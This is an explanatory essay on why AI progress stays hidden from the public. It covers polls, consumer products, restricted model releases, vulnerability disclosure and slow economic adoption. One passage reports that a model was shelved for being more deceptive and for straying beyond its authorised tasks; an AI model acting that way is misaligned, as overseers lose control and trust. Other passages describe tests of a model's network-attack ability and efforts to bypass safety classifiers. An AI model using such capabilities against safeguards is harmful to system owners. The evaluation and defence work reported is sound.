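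Interviews with users suggest instead that their chats with AI had plenty of room to improve. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people chatted with several models and then answered questions about the experience. Every model got a mediocre overall rating, even though such models were scoring very high on exam-style tests at the time. However, software derived those ratings from the interview answers, and users' own scores were much higher.

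The two kinds of evidence suggest different reasons why someone might see no progress. Either the answers were already good enough, or they are still mediocre and the improvement went into something else. In the second case, the user isn't missing any improvement in the answers. A blind comparison of old and new products could help tell the two cases apart.

### Easy questions, wrong answers

On 24 November 2026, four days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Google researchers published a test that includes counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with widely shared social media posts that showed models making elementary errors, then wrote new questions of the same types. Each original question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a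 top model to get wrong. At least one of five existing models had to fail it at least once in four tries. The test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat, the average fell to 86%, and the five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. The best models can therefore answer these questions, but they don't do so consistently.

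Everyday questions are probably easier for models than the ones in the study, since the researchers kept only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. But when so many people are asking, even a tiny failure rate produces many wrong answers, and people share the funniest ones. OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. If each of them asked one simple question a day and 99.9% of the answers were right, there would still be a million wrong answers a day.

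Models can do expert-level work and still make such errors partly because their performance varies from one attempt to the next. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, most runs missed the 27-year-old flaw, but this hardly mattered because one run found it and the researchers could check the result. A person who asks a chatbot to read a bus timetable gets one run and has no one to check the answer. In security research and mathematics, a model is useful if its best attempt succeeds, but a consumer depends on its typical attempt and sometimes gets its worst. A consumer can therefore reasonably conclude that the chatbot can't be trusted to do anything important unsupervised, even if the same model finds flaws that experts missed for decades.

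Some of the errors come from a real lack of ability, mostly in vision. Questions that depended on seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Google's test, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these than with text. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models at reasoning and programming, solved 3. The three people who tried the puzzles averaged 96%. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*, the best models could read an analog clock only about half the time, compared with about 90% for people.

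The puzzle and clock results are from July 2026 or earlier. Vision has improved since, though it was still the main weakness in Google's November test. Willison noticed that leading models released in the second half of the year were much better at visual reasoning and at designing illustrations, which they draw by writing code, and anyone can see the improvement in the drawings.

### What the polls measure

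Polls find that most respondents think AI is advancing too quickly. If they judged its progress only by their own conversations with it, they would probably think it was barely moving. In February 2026, 63% of the US adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. The shares were 71% and 2% in a YouGov (2026) poll in early May, and 64% and 8% by October, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

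People who say AI is moving too fast are partly judging whether its progress is welcome, and they could say so without thinking that any product had improved. A Quinnipiac University poll in March came closer to measuring how much progress people see by asking about their expectations. It found that 51% of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% more slowly.

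The same poll asked how much AI affected people's day-to-day lives. Twenty-one per cent said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all. Half of the public thought AI was moving faster than expected, and the share of Americans who had used it to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51% in the eleven months since April 2025. But the answers about daily life had hardly changed over that period, which is close to OpenAI's prediction that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant".

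People's sense of how fast AI is improving must therefore come largely from outside their own lives, perhaps from the news or from worry about jobs. Of those polled, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

The American public does not seem to underrate how fast AI is moving, which weakens one version of the claim. It may still underrate what AI can do, since a person can believe that AI is advancing quickly without knowing that it finds flaws in web browsers. The polls didn't ask about that. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) hints at this gap. About three in ten adults named chatbots or a particular chatbot as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

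### When consumers saw the gains first

ChatGPT is the best counterexample to the idea that AI gains appear first in hidden domains. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and it had more than a million registered users within five days. After a year it had over 100 million weekly users, and by July 2025 it had 700 million, around a tenth of the world's adults. Trying a chatbot brought the largest change in what most people thought computers could do.

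Specialists had a head start because OpenAI had been selling developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. But few people outside the field had seen what it could do, and most companies and governments had no more experience with it than the general public. Consumers were well ahead of organisations, as Karpathy argued, though they were behind researchers.

Schoolchildren were especially quick to start using ChatGPT, which required no training or paid licence. New York City's schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release, because pupils could use it to write their homework. Schools are still working out how to respond. In September 2026, New York announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into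 Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

Image generators are an even clearer case, because anyone can see errors such as a hand with six fingers. Use jumped as soon as OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better image generator in the spring of 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages involving images and other media spiked in April, then settled at just over 7%, compared with 2% the year before. Almost no free users had used reasoning models, which had been available for months by then. Image generation also improved quickly even though no computer could mark a picture as right or wrong, so rapid progress does not always require checkable rewards.

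Consumers can even see AI progress without recognising it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 28% of Americans said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it.

Chatbots, homework help and image generation have three things in common. Users can judge the results, or think they can. Errors do little harm, because someone who gets a bad poem or a strange hand can try again in a few seconds. And people can start using these tools without waiting for an organisation to change. Nearly everyone lacks the expertise to judge the results of security research. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis has to change how it works, and errors can harm patients, however good the model is.

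Robotaxis are an exception to this pattern. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Passengers can tell whether a ride is smooth, but serious crashes are so rare that judging safety takes statistics from a great many journeys. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

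Driving errors also have serious consequences, and regulators must approve the cars before they can run. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

Consumers got robotaxis anyway because Waymo handled the problems that would normally have put them off. It spent years reducing errors before letting the public in, and it dealt with the regulators, so passengers only had to install an app. A visible product can therefore arrive early even when errors are dangerous and organisations have to change, provided one company is willing to fund all the work. But this approach made expansion slow. By 2026, Waymo had been carrying the public for six years, and most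 people still couldn't call a robotaxi where they lived.

Personal agents are the newest visible product, and they are weaker evidence for the view that consumers see AI gains first. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which both appeared in autumn 2026, act for users through connected accounts. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without waiting for a request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Users can easily tell whether the right shoes arrived, and they don't need an employer's approval to use an agent. But an agent that makes a mistake can now cost them money or send an embarrassing message to the wrong person.

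Specialists used agents before ordinary users did. Programmers had been delegating long tasks to them since 2025, and Clark had his predator-prey simulation nine months before Dots went on sale. OpenAI did not offer Dots to its $20 subscribers until 2 December 2026. That wait was short compared with most technologies, and demand seems to be strong. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though Meta did not say how many had let Muse spend any money.

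## Capabilities and findings kept from the public

AI companies also keep some of their progress from the public on purpose. They use new models themselves for weeks or months before selling them. They release some models only to approved customers, and block certain abilities in others before selling them to everyone. When a model finds a dangerous flaw, the company may keep the details secret until somebody has fixed it.

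Before any release, outsiders may not know that a model exists. After a restricted release, they can read about the model but can't try it. A finding may also stay secret even if it came from a model that anyone can use.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own products and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

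Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it expected others to build similar models before long, perhaps without safeguards. An attacker who gets such a model later will find fewer flaws if defenders have already fixed some. But the head start did not help protect software that no participant examined.

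Anthropic described the model to the public in unusual detail, in a 244-page model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model that was not on general sale.

The best outside check was *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,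 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended company. The model also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The model had improved a good deal in a month, and the public still had no access to it.

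### One model, two products

In June, Anthropic began selling two versions of a model of the same class. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for the Glasswing participants. In Fable, separate AI systems called *classifiers* check for requests related to hacking, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

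Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, and a security researcher might trigger them most of the time. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to bypass them. Outsiders who tried to bypass them for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method that worked in general. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards such a method in a brief test.

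The arrangement continues with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. For most purposes, the public waited about two months for a model of Mythos Preview's class, but people without special access still can't use the model's hacking abilities. The blocking also makes outside measurement harder, because anyone who tested Fable 5's security skills was partly testing Opus 4.8.

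OpenAI adopted a similar policy. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. At first, only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

OpenAI held back the next version for another reason. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Vetting customers would not have solved this, because the danger came from the model's own behaviour. OpenAI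 released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November instead.

### Whether the restriction was marketing

Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing. A company gets a lot of free publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some of the test results support him. On short, isolated tasks, Mythos Preview was not far ahead of models anyone could buy. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it completed more than 85% of the institute's apprentice-level challenges, but that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. AISLE's small models had also recognised one of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although only when AISLE showed them the relevant code.

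The 32-step attack is better evidence of a real lead. Mythos Preview finished it three times, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did in about ten attempts each. If the three models were equally good, the chance that all three successes would come from Mythos Preview would be 10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28, or about 3%.

Anthropic's lead soon narrowed. By May the institute had concluded that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its projected trend for hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer version of Mythos Preview still beat GPT-5.5.

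Anthropic had expected this. A week after the announcement, Jack Clark told a conference that Mythos was "not a special model", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). He predicted that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that open models from China would follow within a year and a half. His remark conflicts with claims that Mythos was unique, but the case for a head start depends on his being right, because there would be no need to hurry if nobody else could build such a model. However, the head start was short compared with the time repairs take. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws found in Anthropic's search of open-source software.

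Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. It charged participants who had used up their free credits $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. Anthropic released even Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because it was unsure how much demand it could meet.

Fear of misuse was probably a real motive for Anthropic, even if the publicity also helped it. The company still blocks hacking in a model it sells to everyone, which is hard to explain by marketing or a shortage of computers. Its classifiers also stop some harmless requests, and it admits that this will frustrate paying customers.

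### Findings held back until someone fixes them

Security researchers kept flaws secret long before AI could find them. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately and waits a fixed time before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a patch within that time, the team normally waits 30 days after the patch so people can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally publishes after 45 days. These deadlines press makers who would otherwise delay a repair, and they limit how long a finding stays hidden.

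For flaws still unpatched in April, Anthropic published only a *cryptographic hash* of the details. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had that document in April. Until then the hash proves very little, because a hash can be calculated from any document, whether or not its contents are true.

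### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In July, Anthropic published two findings about cryptography. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so keeping them secret would have protected little.

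Publication let other people check the work. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether the code recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up, like the one for AES, is harder to check, because even a machine-verified proof needs an expert to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

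Outsiders can't make such checks on the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

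A 90-day deadline would not work well for a finding like this. A patch can remove an ordinary software flaw, but these weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected methods must switch to different ones. The companies recommend the US government's *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations with fewer engineers will take longer. Switching also does not protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied.

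Partial secrecy caused considerable confusion. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a different result, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later, the US National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. One official notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while another found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. The joint statement cleared up some of the confusion by explaining that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the attack announced on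 30 November.

Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the secret findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, called the discovery new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The public can therefore be fairly confident that AI found something important in cryptography, but cannot tell how important it is.

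### How far AI speeds up the companies' own research

Companies' internal use of unreleased models matters most if those models help build the next ones. The best estimate comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

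The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed it, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report might help settle the matter.

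Other measures of the speed-up are weaker. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Asking staff how much AI helps them has not worked well either. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

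Anthropic's public account was also more definite than its private one. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numbers barely differ, but a reader of the public version would have thought a doubling was still some way off.

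### How large the hidden gap could be

Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months, and that the public gets each model *L* months after the company's staff start using it. In *L* months, capability doubles *L*/*D* times. The staff are therefore ahead of the public by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

With a release lag of 6 months and a capability doubling time of 4 months, the best unreleased model is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable as the best public one. If capability means the time horizon, and the public model can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours, the unreleased model can complete tasks that take a person about 28 hours. That doesn't make it 2.8 times as useful, since much of a job may consist of things that neither model can do.

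Estimates of the doubling time vary a lot. For hacking, the AI Security Institute put it at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and The Decoder notes that nobody knows whether the later jump was a new trend or a single event. For METR's mostly software-based tests, *METR Time Horizons* calculates recent growth of about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, but expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. These figures give very different gaps:

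| Doubling time | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The lag is harder to estimate because companies seldom say when they started using a model. In April, Anthropic said that it had spent "the past few weeks" using Mythos Preview to find flaws. The news site gentic.news dates internal testing to February, though the same passage gives the wrong release date for Opus 4.6. If February is right, Anthropic's staff had the model about two months before the Glasswing participants and about four months before the public got a comparable one in June. The public's lag is longer for hacking and is still growing.

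A single company's lag can also overstate the gap, because people can use the best public model from any company. If OpenAI releases a model as good as one Anthropic is withholding, Anthropic is no longer keeping much capability from the public. The gap shrinks suddenly with each major release and then widens again, so any single figure is at best an average.

Faster research inside the companies would widen the gap even if they released models as promptly as before. If the pace of progress doubled, a doubling time of 4 months would become 2, and a 6-month lag would produce a gap of a factor of 8 instead of 2.8. To keep the gap at 2.8, a company would have to cut the lag to 3 months. But the shortest doubling times in the table may already reflect some of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, in which case halving them would count part of it twice.

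## How slow adoption delays visible effects

Even a model that anyone can buy may change little for years. To gain much from it, a firm may have to change its jobs, its equipment or the order in which people do things, and those changes cost money before they earn any. Economists' best-known example of this delay is the electrification of American factories, which took about forty years to produce large gains.

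### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still provided well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but didn't pass 50% until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David popularized this example in 1990 and returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

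Factories became more efficient just as late. *Total factor productivity* measures output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In manufacturing, it grew less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

Early electric motors brought little gain because factories used them like steam engines. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Most early electric factories kept the shafts, with each motor turning a section that drove a group of machines (*group drive*). The large gains came with *unit drive*, a motor for each machine. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. One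 department could also stop for changes while the rest kept running.

Owners had good reason to wait, because a steam-driven plant that still worked wasn't worth scrapping and electricity from regional utilities only became much cheaper after about 1914. The surge also had other causes. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 factory wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, attributes about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

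Forty years is a poor guide to how long AI will take, because that delay depended on the price of power and the life of buildings, and few firms need a new building to use AI. But the summary also describes a difference that could make the delay longer for AI. The owner of a steam engine has to choose a replacement when it wears out, but a firm may never have to redesign its records and procedures, because they don't wear out.

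### Computers and the J-curve

David was responding to a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow described in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). Productivity growth stayed slow for years afterwards. American output per hour grew by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3% a year from 1950 to 1972.

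Economists mostly argued that statisticians were missing the gains, that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that the gains were real but late. David favoured the last explanation. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, also considered whether computers were still too small a share of the economy's capital to matter much. That fits David's view, since he estimated that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories at the start of the twentieth century. Growth in output per hour returned to around 2% a year in the late 1990s. The timing supports a delay, although it doesn't prove that computers caused the recovery.

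The delay can even look like a decline in productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a new technology needs a lot of investment, such as training people and rewriting procedures, that national accounts measure poorly because it is intangible.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. Statisticians count 100 employees producing 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm is also building something valuable. In the third year, all 100 return to their usual work, and the new procedures let them produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the gain because part of it is the return on two years of work that nobody counted as investment. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past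 its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US figures to include uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 came out 15.9% above the official level. That adjustment is little help in estimating how much AI investment the accounts are missing now. A dip also doesn't prove that a payoff is coming, because the first two years would have looked the same if the ten employees had designed procedures that didn't work.

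### Why the average lags behind the adopters

Firms also adopt a technology at different times. Economists often describe this with a *logistic curve*, which rises slowly while there are few adopters to copy, then quickly, then slowly again when few firms are left:

share of firms = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *t* is the year, *m* is the year in which half the firms have adopted, and *r* is the growth rate. Suppose *m* is 6, *r* is 0.8 a year, and every adopter produces 20% more. At that rate, the number of adopters slightly more than doubles each year at first.

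| Year | Share of firms that have adopted | Average gain across all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 96% | 19% |

The technology is as good in year 2 as in year 10, but the average gain in year 2 is 0.8%, which would be too small to distinguish from an economy's normal ups and downs. Around year 6, the average gain rises by about four percentage points a year, which is large enough to notice easily.

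The example overstates early gains because it assumes that firms benefit as soon as they adopt. Factories with group drive counted as electrified long before they gained much. If each firm needs four years to redesign its work after adopting, only those that adopted by year 2 will have finished by year 6. The average gain in output would then be only 0.8%, even though half of all firms would be using the technology.

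### One fast step in a slow process

Within a firm, AI may speed up one step of a job and leave the rest unchanged. If writing code is 36% of the work of producing software and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a project that took 100 hours would take 64 + 36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 hours, so the same people could produce about 30% more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 64 hours would remain, and output could rise by 56% at most.

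The 36% is only an illustration, chosen to match the results of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The paper studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. With all of them, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many *commits* (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many *pull requests* (requests to add changes to the main version of a project). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

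Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort such as review. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review. They estimate 0.25, which is close to zero. If a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, then in their model 2.8 times as much code raises that output by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, so better code-writing alone would add almost nothing more.

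Relieving the bottleneck would help much more. In the 100-hour project, doubling the speed of everything except writing code would raise output by 47% on its own. Combined with the faster coding, it would raise output by 123%, far more than the sum of the separate gains. Modest progress in reviewing and testing could therefore produce gains that years of progress in writing code had not.

Even when more software is released, consumers may not notice. The study also covers four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't be used to tell which. The study also excludes software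 that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit.

### What the firm surveys show

Most firms use AI, but few report that it has affected their productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used some form of AI, 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected about 2.3%.

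These averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, such as a gain of less than 5% or more than 5%, which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 2.5% and 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a per cent might well have answered "no impact". Productivity also meant sales per employee, so work that became better or less tiresome without bringing in more sales did not count. The executives' forecasts deserve some weight because the survey's regular participants have predicted their own firms' sales and employment fairly well, but they have had much less practice at predicting the effects of AI.

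An average near zero can also hide changes that cancel out. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used another survey of executives and found little evidence that AI would soon reduce total employment. But routine clerical jobs were declining, and relative demand for skilled technical workers was growing.

The effect executives reported, 0.29% over three years, is about a tenth of a percentage point a year and would hardly show up in national productivity statistics. American executives, however, forecast that AI will add 2.3% over three years, or about three-quarters of a point a year. A gain of that size should become visible if it lasts.

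Growth in total output is a poor substitute for productivity figures, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later makes good use of it.

### How much faster AI is spreading

By most measures, AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Consumers took up ChatGPT within months, and firms followed soon after. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share was much lower but also rose quickly, from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues note that published estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, probably because surveys differ in timing, wording and who answers, so only figures from the same survey are worth comparing.

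The logistic formula can be used to compare speeds roughly. The American firms' rise from 5% to 18% in 22 months implies a growth rate of about 0.8 a year, the same as in the table. Factory electrification went from 5% to 11% in the five years after 1899, a rate of about 0.17. Each estimate rests on only two points, and the American firms expected to reach only 21% by mid-2026, which implies a rate closer to 0.4. That would still be more than twice the rate for electric motors.

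However, the two shares are not directly comparable, because the factory figure is the share of mechanical power that came from electricity, whereas a firm can count as an AI user if it only drafts some text with a chatbot. Working time is a closer equivalent. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week, which is close to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. But AI reached that level three years after ChatGPT's release, while electricity took 18 years from Edison's first stations. Among British executives, average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. Hours of use may also understate how much work AI does, since an agent can keep working after its user stops.

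### Why finding flaws needs so little adoption

Bug finding avoids most of these delays. One researcher with an agent and a short script can search a program that millions of people use, without any of them changing their habits or any company reorganising. A confirmed flaw is valuable immediately because the software's maker can repair it, a reward programme may pay for it, and an attacker could use it.

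The number of adopters matters much less in vulnerability discovery than in most industries. Suppose the world has 1,000 researchers who each find one flaw a month, and ten of them get a tool that lets them find 100 each. The monthly total rises from 1,000 to 1,990, so adoption by 1% of researchers nearly doubles the number of flaws found. In most industries, so few adopters can't raise the total this much. A restaurant that becomes a hundred times as efficient still can't cook dinner for every other restaurant's customers, so the average improves only as other restaurants adopt the same methods. Mathematics is like bug finding in this respect, because a theorem needs only one proof.

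Slow adoption of visible products gives hidden domains a head start unrelated to how developers train models. Software as a whole has not had the same advantage because, although one programmer can write an app for everyone, each user still has to find it, try it and stop using something else.

Bottlenecks affect the later stages of security work. Someone has to check what the agents report, and Anthropic already has a long queue of reports to check. Patching is slower still, because a maintainer has to write and release the fix and each system owner has to install it. Protection therefore grows with the share of owners who install the patch, much as the average gain in the table grows with the share of firms that adopt AI. Attackers face less delay because they don't need system owners to adopt anything.

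### Whether slow diffusion limits the impact itself

Calling an effect delayed assumes that it will eventually arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. They think it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it.

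"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and argues that each has its own speed limit. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. AI has an impact only when better models become products that spread through the economy.

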